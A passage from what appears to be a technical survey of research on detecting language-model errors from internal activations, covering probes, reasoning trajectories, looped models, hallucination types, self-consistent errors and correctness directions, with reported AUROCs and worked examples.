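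The wrong answers in these tests came from the datasets, not the model, so the LSTM may have detected that an answer was implausible to the model. In that case, it would miss errors that match the model's beliefs. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tracked activations across layers as four models produced their own answers to short factual questions. At a certain layer the answer "arrives", and from that layer on, the activations for all questions with that answer lie near a common center. Wrong answers arrive in the same way, with activations near the center for the wrong answer.

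### From one written step to the next

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it solved GSM8K math problems with a chain of thought, writing out its reasoning in numbered steps before answering. The paper recorded the activation just before each step's label and just before the marker for the final answer. Between the first two labels, the final-layer activation moved about 170 units in both correct and incorrect solutions. Between the last label and the answer marker, it moved 115 units in correct solutions and 102 in incorrect ones.

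A classifier using the last activation and the last movement had an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. The last activation alone averaged 0.81, so the path added only about 0.02. At the best layer, averaged over three runs, the classifier reached 0.852, compared with 0.765 for output features such as entropy and 0.649 for the number of steps. Balancing the solutions by length hardly changed its score. But the last written step may already contain the answer by the time the model reaches the answer marker, so the classifier may be detecting whether an existing answer is correct instead of predicting whether the model will reach a correct one.

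The signal also depended on the task. The same classifier's score fell to 0.73 on harder math problems, 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on GSM8K when the model could choose its own format.

Sun and colleagues used one solution per problem, so they compared right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. A score can do well in such an across-question test just by tracking how hard the questions are. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A score based only on whether the question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.81. This score would do no better than chance in a within-question test, which compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

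Difficulty probably doesn't explain everything that Sun and colleagues found, because the model's answers changed when they altered the path of its activations. When a solution strayed from the average path of correct solutions, the researchers nudged the activations back toward it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems but barely changed on problems with five or fewer steps.

### Finding the first wrong step

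In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) try to find the first wrong step in a solution, which a score for the whole solution can't identify. In their account, correct reasoning makes similar kinds of moves from step to step, and the first error is a sudden departure from that pattern.

They average the activations within each step to get one vector per step. To remove differences in topic and style, they then look for directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps. If $\mu_0$ and $C_0$ are the mean and covariance of correct steps, and $\mu_1$ and $C_1$ those of first errors, these directions are the top eigenvectors of

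$$M=(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top+C_1-\alpha C_0 .$$

The method is called contrastive principal component analysis, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids directions in which correct steps vary. With $\alpha=1$, a direction scores 0 if both groups have the same mean and a variance of 4. A direction scores $2^2+2-1=5$ if the means differ by 2, errors have a variance of 2 and correct steps have a variance of 1.

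"Transport" refers to moving a point onto the cloud of correct steps, measured here by the point's average squared distance from the points in the cloud. If the cloud has points at −1 and 1, a step at 3 has an average squared distance of $(16+4)/2=10$. The full score covers a step's position, its change from the previous step and the change in that change.

A small network called the teacher turns seven such features into a probability of error. The teacher can't work as a detector because it needs labels for the solution it scores: it measures the other steps from the average of the correct ones. Alvarez and Baheri therefore treat it as an upper bound on the signal. They also train a student network on the labels and the teacher's probabilities. The student takes the raw activations of the whole solution as input and needs no labels once trained. The table gives AUROCs for individual steps.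 ProcessBench and PRM800K consist of math solutions with a label for each step.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| Student | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.644 |

The teacher's scores could be high even without any signal because, as in Liang and colleagues' test on real facts, the correct cases determine the reference point. Suppose a solution has six steps with random activations, and someone labels three of them correct at random. In the 16 dimensions that Alvarez and Baheri use, the distance from the average of those three would be greater for a "wrong" step than for a "correct" one 91% of the time. With ten steps labeled correct, it would still be greater 65% of the time.

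The labels create a problem for the student too, because they mark every step after the first error as wrong. Later steps are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, and a network that reads the whole solution can use a step's position to predict its label. When the task was to find the first wrong step, the student was right on only 34% of ProcessBench solutions, compared with 46% for token entropy.

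When Alvarez and Baheri trained on one language model and tested on another, the teacher's AUROC stayed above 0.90, while the student's fell to between 0.33 and 0.59. They conclude that the geometric signal is general and that the student fails to learn it. But the advantage of measuring from the average of the correct steps would also carry over, because it doesn't depend on the language model.

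They prove that their method finds the first error with high probability under three assumptions:

- Correct steps and first errors differ along some direction at the chosen layer.
- The first error stands out by more than correct steps normally fluctuate.
- The student preserves this gap on new models and data.

They say that no detector based on geometry alone is guaranteed to find an error whose activations look like those of correct reasoning. In the projected space, 84% of first errors lay outside the typical range of correct steps, but only 41% of the steps after them did. A model's activations may therefore look much the same when it continues from a mistake as when it reasons correctly.

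### Chaos in a chain of thought

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) ask in *Chaos in reason* whether a model's reasoning is chaotic. In a chaotic system, stretching moves two nearly identical starting states apart exponentially, while folding keeps both within a limited region, much as a baker rolls out dough and folds it over.

They measured stretching and folding with the Jacobian $J$ of each part of a layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. If $D$ is the number of dimensions, $\lVert J\rVert_F^2/D$ is the average factor by which the squared length of a random nudge grows. This factor was above 1 for the feed-forward blocks in all but the first few layers, so those blocks stretch nudges on average. The attention blocks also stretched nudges in at least some directions in every layer. Normalization causes the folding because it rescales the activation to a standard length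 and removes the part of a nudge that points along the activation.

Jaca and colleagues then nudged the prompt's token vectors slightly and let the model write, always choosing the most likely token. In about 90% of cases, the original and nudged runs produced the same text until a single token differed and their activations jumped apart. Because of this jump, exponential curves fit the growth in distance between the activations poorly, and finite-time Lyapunov exponents are hard to estimate. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) avoids choosing single tokens and still reports chaos in 13% to 24% of settings for one small Qwen model.

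Jaca and colleagues also drew recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments when the activations are close together. The plots for the last layer had many short diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of a path run side by side and then separate.

These results don't show whether chaos is associated with errors, because the experiments didn't compare right and wrong answers. The example prompts ask for essays on interstellar propulsion and on childhood and personality, which have no single right answer. On a math problem, two runs could diverge in wording and still reach the same result.

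### Models that can settle

A looped model applies the same layers several times to each token, so its state $z$ can reach a fixed point $z^*$, where another pass $F$ through the layers changes nothing ($F(z^*)=z^*$). In practice, researchers look for a very small change instead. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses a threshold of 2% of the activation's length for Huginn, a looped language model.

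Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro kept drifting. One reason is that the first three feed the original input back in on every loop, through a step that can also shrink the old state. For example, if each loop halves the state and adds 1, the state approaches 2 from any starting point, but without the halving it grows forever.

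A model's state can settle on a wrong answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped network that solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. In some of its failures, the state settled on a fixed point with a wrong grid. The network also often changed a correct grid into a wrong one on puzzles with only a row or a single cell missing, where it remained stable only about 75% of the time. Training on easier puzzles as well removed this instability.

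*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports that another looped network produced a few Sudoku grids that were stable but wrong. The paper suggests checking the grid against the rules and restarting if it breaks one, but a factual answer such as a state capital has no such rules to check it against.

*LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) shows that a network can go back to following a rule correctly after an error and still have the wrong answer. Kavuncu and Hafez trained small looped transformers on Rule 30, a chaotic rule that repeatedly updates a row of 64 cells, with one update per loop. In six types of network, part of the stored state faded on each loop, and small errors died out. When Kavuncu and Hafez did enough damage to flip some cells, these networks went back to applying the rule correctly in 52% to 94% of cases. But they applied it to a wrong row, which never turns back into the true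 one under Rule 30.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Jan Kirin tested for difficulty directly in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The main model, a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, runs its 48 layers four times per token. Kirin trained a linear probe on activations from three layers on all four loops. The study doesn't test whether settling predicts correctness, because Ouro's states drift.

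In the main task, the model was given invented logic puzzles and had to decide from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It wrote four answers to each puzzle. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by then. Because every excerpt was the same length, the probe couldn't use length to identify wrong answers.

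The table gives AUROCs across questions. Question features include prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required. The last column gives the gain from adding activations to the baseline, with its 95% interval.

| Test and baseline | Baseline | Activations | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First puzzle set: token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
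| Second puzzle set: token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second puzzle set: confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| GSM8K: confidence and question features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |
| Second puzzle set, another version of Ouro: confidence and question features | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) |

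On the second set, adding question features to the baseline cut the gain by about two thirds, to 0.053, and its interval now included zero. Kirin had also changed how the probe combined its inputs, so question difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

More of the signal remained when comparing answers to the same puzzle. On the second set, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for confidence and question features. Difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

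The probe seems to have detected which answer stated its conclusion earlier. In most pairs, that was the wrong answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier, but in only 52% of the others. This information was also in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens was right in 75% of the original 73 pairs. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on the other version of Ouro, and neither result was clearly better than chance.

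Tracking activations across loops did show when information about answer quality becomes readable. In a separate test, probes ranked finished answers from several sources. At layer 8, they put a best answer first 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance was 28%. On the first loop, probes trained on the last loop worked nearly as well as probes trained on the first, so the signal mostly grew stronger along a direction that was already present. Similar probes also worked on an ordinary transformer, so the signal doesn't depend on looping.

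Once all four answers to a puzzle were finished, the early probe did not measurably improve on a baseline that included how well the answers agreed. But among answers that agreed with every other usable answer to the same puzzle, the probe still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. Only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong, and they are the study's closest match to entrenched errors. This test compared answers to different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain the result. Comparing answers to the same puzzle can't rule that out, because when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is no right answer to compare it with.

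## Which errors look like knowledge inside the model?

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a language model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with *Chicago*. Obama taught law and entered politics in Chicago, so the two names often appear together in the training text. The model has learned a real association but wrongly used it to fill in his birthplace. If the model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with *Portland*, it probably has no information about her and has simply produced a plausible city.

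In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use these examples to argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or false. They call errors like *Chicago* associated hallucinations and errors like *Portland* unassociated hallucinations. People make associated errors too. The paper gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a true statement, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

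### Sorting the wrong answers

Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the output changed. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so blocking it cuts the answer off from whatever the early layers retrieved about that person.

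They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, in bits, ranges from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for sets with no token in common. If blocking lowers one name's probability from 90% to 10% and raises another's from 10% to 90%, the divergence is 0.53. They classed a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's counts were similar.

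The rule counts every correct answer as recalled knowledge, even if blocking barely affects it, but counts an error as an associated hallucination only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. By this rule, 16% of LLaMA's errors are associated hallucinations, and a lower threshold would raise that share.

### What the sorting rule builds in

Some of the similarities between associated errors and correct answers follow from the rule itself. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the strong flow of attention from the name to the last token. They also corrupted the activations at the name, and they treat the result as independent evidence. But those activations can affect the answer only through attention, so this experiment largely repeats the attention result.

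The rule probably also selects confident errors. If a model spreads its probability over hundreds of names, blocking the subject usually leaves another wide spread, so the divergence is small. A large divergence is more likely when one answer started with a high probability. It's therefore unsurprising that associated errors had low output entropy, as correct answers did.

The link with popularity is more independent, because Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed people, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up 29% of all errors. The rule also doesn't use the length of the activations at the name. That length was about the same for associated errors as for correct answers, and about 5% smaller for unassociated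 errors in the middle layers.

The geometry at the last token follows partly from the rule, because activations for different people should spread apart when a lot of information about each person reaches that token. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity within a group was about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but 0.5 for unassociated errors. The unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while the associated errors were mixed in with the correct answers.

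The silhouette coefficient is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.397 between correct answers and unassociated errors, but only 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors. However, two groups that overlap in most directions can still differ along one, and a trained probe can find such a direction.

### Detecting and refusing them

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, along with those of three signals that don't use activations.

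| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Associated errors differ from knowledge inside the model, but too little to be of much use. The best probe separates the two well above chance, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72. At a cutoff of 0.5, detection caught 60% of associated errors while flagging 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% while flagging 7.5% of correct answers.

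They also tried to train the model to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, compared with 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate to only 33%. Even a perfect filter for unassociated errors would leave 4,912 answers, of which 1,406 (29%) would be wrong.

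### What an average hides

As with entrenched and unstable errors, the overall AUROC is the average for each kind of error, weighted by how common it is. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones. With LLaMA's mixture, the overall AUROC is

$$0.84\times0.90+0.16\times0.60=0.85.$$

The overall score gives little reason to work on the harder errors. Raising the AUROC on unassociated errors from 0.90 to 0.95 would bring the overall score to 0.89. Raising it on associated errors, the harder ones, from 0.60 to 0.90 would bring the overall score only to 0.90.

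### Errors that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues sorted errors by the model's behavior rather than its internal computation. They call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

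A larger model's self-consistent errors may not be the same ones a smaller model makes. Larger models may give steadier answers, so a larger model could correct some of the smaller model's self-consistent errors but start repeating one wrong answer to questions where the smaller model's wrong answers varied.

Tan and colleagues then tested four families of detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used equal numbers of self-consistent and varying errors, so that neither kind had more training data. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models and two datasets:

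| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Probes on two models, other dataset | 0.83 | 0.92 |

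Semantic entropy does worse than chance because of how Tan and colleagues define these errors. A self-consistent error has practically zero entropy, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. Suppose 90% of correct answers also have zero entropy and the other 10% have slightly more. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.45.

Tan and colleagues' probes did better than Cheang and colleagues' probes did on associated errors. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues took the activation after the model had written its answer, while Cheang and colleagues took it at the end of the prompt. Science and trivia questions also vary more in difficulty than questions about parents and birthdays, which can raise a probe's score. The drop from 0.81 to 0.75 on a different dataset suggests that some of the success of Tan and colleagues' probes came from features specific to one dataset.

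### What a second model adds

For the last two rows of the table, Tan and colleagues also passed each question and answer through a second model. They trained a probe on that model's activations and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. They did this because self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

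When the second model is larger, most of the improvement may come from its greater knowledge. Detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from its own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Using only Qwen2.5-72B's activations gave 0.869, and the best weighting of the two models gave the smaller model's activations zero weight. Llama-3.1-70B's activations gave 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen2.5-7B's.

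Adding a small second model also helped, which is hard to explain by the second model knowing more. Llama-3.2-3B's activations scored 0.813 alone, lower than the original model's activations, but the two sets combined scored 0.845. The two models must therefore contain partly different information about whether the answer is correct.

### A repeated error in one model can vary in another

The two kinds of error are hard to compare because the usual detectors measure agreement between answers, which is also what defines the kinds. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by sampling three answers per question from four models and keeping the questions on which all three were wrong. They called the error a Ghost if at least two of the answers matched and a Flickering error if none did. In one Ghost error, a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays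 answered baseball three times (he plays football). In a Flickering error, it was asked who composed *The Mission* and answered "various", James Horner and The Doors (it was Ennio Morricone).

Disagreement between answers detected Flickering errors with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96 and Ghost errors with AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues don't count this as independent evidence, since they had used disagreement to define the groups. When they instead measured variation in the wording or meaning of the full responses, the gap between the two groups' AUROCs shrank from at least 0.35 to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But these measures are still based on the same three responses, and responses with the same answer naturally resemble each other.

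Darshan and colleagues' best test needs only one response. It uses the two diffusion models they studied, LLaDA and Dream, which start from a blank text and fill it in over many steps. The test records when the model settled on each answer token and how confident it was before and at that moment. For LLaDA, the detector still did better on Flickering errors than on Ghosts, by 0.09 to 0.12 AUROC on each of the three datasets. Dream showed the same pattern, but it was statistically significant on only one dataset. The AUROC for Ghosts was between 0.60 and 0.79, so a repeated error can leave some trace in the way the model arrives at it.

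Models differ greatly in how often they repeat their errors. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of errors for three of the models but only 16% to 30% for Dream. On 181 of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA repeated its wrong answer while Dream's answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17. So the question alone doesn't determine whether a model will repeat its error.

### Errors that no rewording corrects

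An error that persists through resampling might disappear when someone rephrases the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B the same questions in many wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, at least one version of the question led to the correct answer for 62% of errors, while 36% stayed wrong throughout.

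Telling the model it could say "I don't know" reduced the persistent errors from 36% to 4%. This drop somewhat overstates the effect, because a single "I don't know" in any version was enough to stop an error from counting as persistent. Still, many errors that look entrenched may persist only because the prompt didn't offer "I don't know" as an option.

The remaining 4% were the hardest to detect. Methods that estimate uncertainty missed 50% of them, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct. The methods that use internal states were the best at finding persistent errors, and those that look for doubt in the answer's wording were the worst.

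### Different causes, different detectors

Tong and colleagues give an example of a model that has the right information but doesn't use it. The prompt describes a musician who is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars, and asks whether he is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model picks Clapton.

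In their account, phrases in the prompt activate "keys", or learned associations that each lead to an answer. The odds of the right key $k_r$ over the wrong key $k_w$ depend on how common each was in training and how well each fits the question $x$:

$$\frac{P(k_r\mid x)}{P(k_w\mid x)}=\frac{P(k_r)}{P(k_w)}\times\frac{P(x\mid k_r)}{P(x\mid k_w)}.$$

If the association with Clapton is four times as common as the one with Stewart, but the question fits Stewart twice as well, the model gives Clapton twice the probability of Stewart. This is Bayes' rule, applied on the assumption that a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training text.

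The detector removes the most influential phrase and measures how the model's preference changes. If the model wrongly picked Clapton, removing "Warner Bros. Records" should shift its preference to Stewart, because the clue about the All-Stars remains. If the model correctly picked Stewart, removing the All-Stars clue should leave it with no clear preference. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns.

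Tong and colleagues expect the best detector to depend on the cause of the error:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Best detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | Even the right key leads to no clear answer | Uncertainty or activations |
| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to a wrong answer | Outside evidence |
| Distraction | A wrong key beats the right one | Removing phrases |
| Unstable inference | Several keys or lines of reasoning are about equally strong | Uncertainty or activations |

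Some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this table. On questions about scientists where a separate test had shown that the model knew the relevant facts, distraction caused 57% of the errors. Removing phrases had an AUROC of 0.910 on these questions, compared with 0.730 for the best method based on activations and 0.593 for the best based on uncertainty. On GSM8K, removing phrases scored 0.747, below the 0.806 for activations and 0.790 for uncertainty.

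Removing phrases worked unexpectedly well on TriviaQA. It had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.823 for outside evidence, even though distraction caused only 11% of the errors there and wrong knowledge caused 48%. The classifier must therefore also respond to something other than distraction.

The result of 0.910 also doesn't cover errors from wrong knowledge, because that set of questions contained no such errors. An answer of *Chicago* could come from distraction or from wrong knowledge. If the model answers *Honolulu* when the question is worded differently, distraction caused the error. If it never does, the model may have learned the wrong birthplace.

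### Refusals are easier to see than errors

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked for visible groups in activations from just before a model starts to answer. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, refused 147, and answered the other 402 incorrectly. Kazei calls these incorrect answers confabulations. The refusals formed a distinct cluster in a two-dimensional projection of the last layer's activations, made without labels. A probe separated refusals from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.944.

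The wording of the questions could have caused this, because every refusal was on a question about something after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. Kazei therefore compared the probe with classifiers that used only the prompt. The probe was more accurate by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but only by 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. For predicting correctness on Qwen, the advantage was only 2.4 points. On obscure facts from before the cutoff, the probe was less accurate than a prompt-only classifier.

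The refusal direction mainly represents the opening words, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei pushed the activations preceding confabulations strongly in that direction, 97% of the responses opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Pushing strongly in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations but left 93% of correct answers correct. The cluster therefore shows how the response is about to begin, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows the fact.

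Kazei also searched 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder and found none that marked confabulation in general. This is compatible with the clear cluster of unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues found, because they used only four sentence templates. When the model has little information about a person, the activations mostly reflect the template, so they resemble one another. Kazei's questions were more varied, so the errors were less likely to cluster.

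### Will larger models make fewer of these errors?

The number of self-consistent errors stays steady in models up to 72 billion parameters, which is the most direct evidence that size alone won't solve the problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding. Between the smallest and largest groups of models, the hallucination rate fell from 84% to 32% on requests for theoretically impossible things, but only from 88% to 61% on prompts with plausible names for nonexistent things, such as software packages.

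Newer, more capable models still make such errors, though some make few. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports hallucination rates from 2.5% to 37% for GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions designed to trigger misleading associations. In many of these errors, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studied small networks with too few dimensions to store all their facts separately. Between 78% and 84% of their errors gave a different fact about the right subject, as with *Chicago*, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. In theory, a network with enough dimensions would make no such errors, so greater capacity should prevent some of them, though it wouldn't stop a model from learning a falsehood that its training text repeats.

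### Will better detectors find them?

Errors can be easier to detect in larger models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found no usable signal of hallucination in the activations of its smallest models, but found that one emerged between about 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Above that range, training may matter more than size. On questions from the dataset PopQA, Kazei's correctness probe beat classifiers that used only the prompt by 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but incorrectly as a possible explanation. If that is the cause, developers could use similar training to make errors easier to detect. The comparison doesn't show whether this would work for associated errors.

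Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, are also more optimistic than Cheang and colleagues. They trained probes on 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, then blocked attention to the important words in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". Some of the probes' predictions changed, so they depended on the link between question and answer. This happened more often with popular subjects. Other predictions stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question, which means they depended on the answer alone. Using different probes for the two cases, and related methods, raised the AUROC by up to 10%.

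Their finding is still compatible with Cheang and colleagues' argument. Associated errors also have a strong link between question and answer, so a probe that relies on that link could classify *Chicago* as knowledge. The improvement was measured across whole datasets and could come mostly from easier errors. The average gains from other proposed remedies could too, though Liew and colleagues did test loss curvature separately on entrenched errors.

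Checking answers with a second model may become less effective as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6% is not directly comparable with the 60%, because it also counts questions that the second model got right.

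Checking answers against a reliable outside source, when one exists, avoids this problem. On Tong and colleagues' full set of questions about scientists, a checker that compared both candidate answers with the scientists' profiles had an AUROC of 0.987, while the best method without the profiles reached 0.797.

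## Do correctness directions measure truth or the model's own preference?

A reliable outside source isn't always available, so researchers have kept looking for signs of correctness in the model's activations. The simplest is a single direction in activation space that points from wrong answers toward right ones. Several such directions distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. But a model usually prefers right answers, so a direction that tracked only the model's preference would also do well on most questions. It would fail on entrenched errors, where the model prefers the wrong answer.

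### Subtracting wrong answers from right ones

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, give a model a question followed by one possible answer. They record the activation at the last token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers in most models, and scale it to length 1. For each question, they subtract the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They then average these differences over $N$ questions:

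$$\bar d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{right}}-\bar h_i^{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

A new answer with activation $h$ gets the score $h\cdot\bar d/\lVert\bar d\rVert$, its projection onto this direction. The answer with the highest score wins.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and were not scaled. For one question, the right answer is at (6, 2) and the wrong one at (1, 0). For another, they are at (4, 9) and (1, 5). Subtracting wrong from right gives (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). If a new question has possible answers at (5, 2) and (2, 5), their scores along this direction are 5.2 and 4.6, so the method picks the first.

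Subtraction cancels whatever the right and wrong answers to a question share, such as its topic. It keeps every other average difference between them. If an activation were simply a sum of separate features, the result would be

$$\bar d=t+\Delta m\,p+\Delta s\,c .$$

$t$ is a direction for truth, if the model has one, and $p$ is a direction for the model's preference. $\Delta m$ is how much more the model prefers right answers than wrong ones, on average. The last term stands for a cue in the wording, such as the word "no", and $\Delta s$ is how much more common that cue is in right answers. Real activations may not add up this neatly, but the formula gives an idea of what should happen when the questions change.

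Fifty labeled questions were enough to get a useful direction in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues compared using this direction to choose answers with choosing the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability per token. The direction raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions by 10 to 32 percentage points, with Qwen2.5-7B going from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from between 29% and 40% to between 72% and 81%. When used to detect whether a single answer was correct, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693 on ARC with Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for text probability.

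### A signal in a few dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they fed the models right and wrong answers from a dataset instead of having the models write their own. Linear probes reached AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA questions outside the training set.

Among subspaces found by partial least squares, a method that finds the directions in which activations vary most closely with the labels, those with 2 to 8 dimensions detected correctness best. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the AUROC was 0.758 with three directions and 0.621 with 32, while for Qwen2.5-14B it barely fell, from 0.951 to 0.939. The added directions may still contain information about correctness, because a classifier with more directions can also fit more noise. In nine of the 11 models, a probe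 on the full activation beat the best of these small subspaces. For Gemma-2-2B, the full probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.861 for the best subspace.

Within the small subspace, Cho and colleagues scored each answer by whether it was closer to the average right answer or the average wrong one. This method performed within 0.02 of a trained probe. It is nearly the same as projecting onto the direction between the two averages.

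They also added the direction to Qwen2-7B's activations as it generated answers, and its error rate on 617 TruthfulQA questions fell from 56% to 52%. Subtracting the direction raised the rate to 61%, while random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one point. Erasing the direction reduced detection to chance in all five models they tried. This shows that the linear signal depends on the direction, but not that the model uses the direction to answer. In a third test, they swapped parts of the activations between right and wrong examples, and the effect was strongest when they swapped one to five dimensions.

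The advantage over the model's output was large only on misconceptions. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2-7B. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

| Questions | P(True) | Nearest average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
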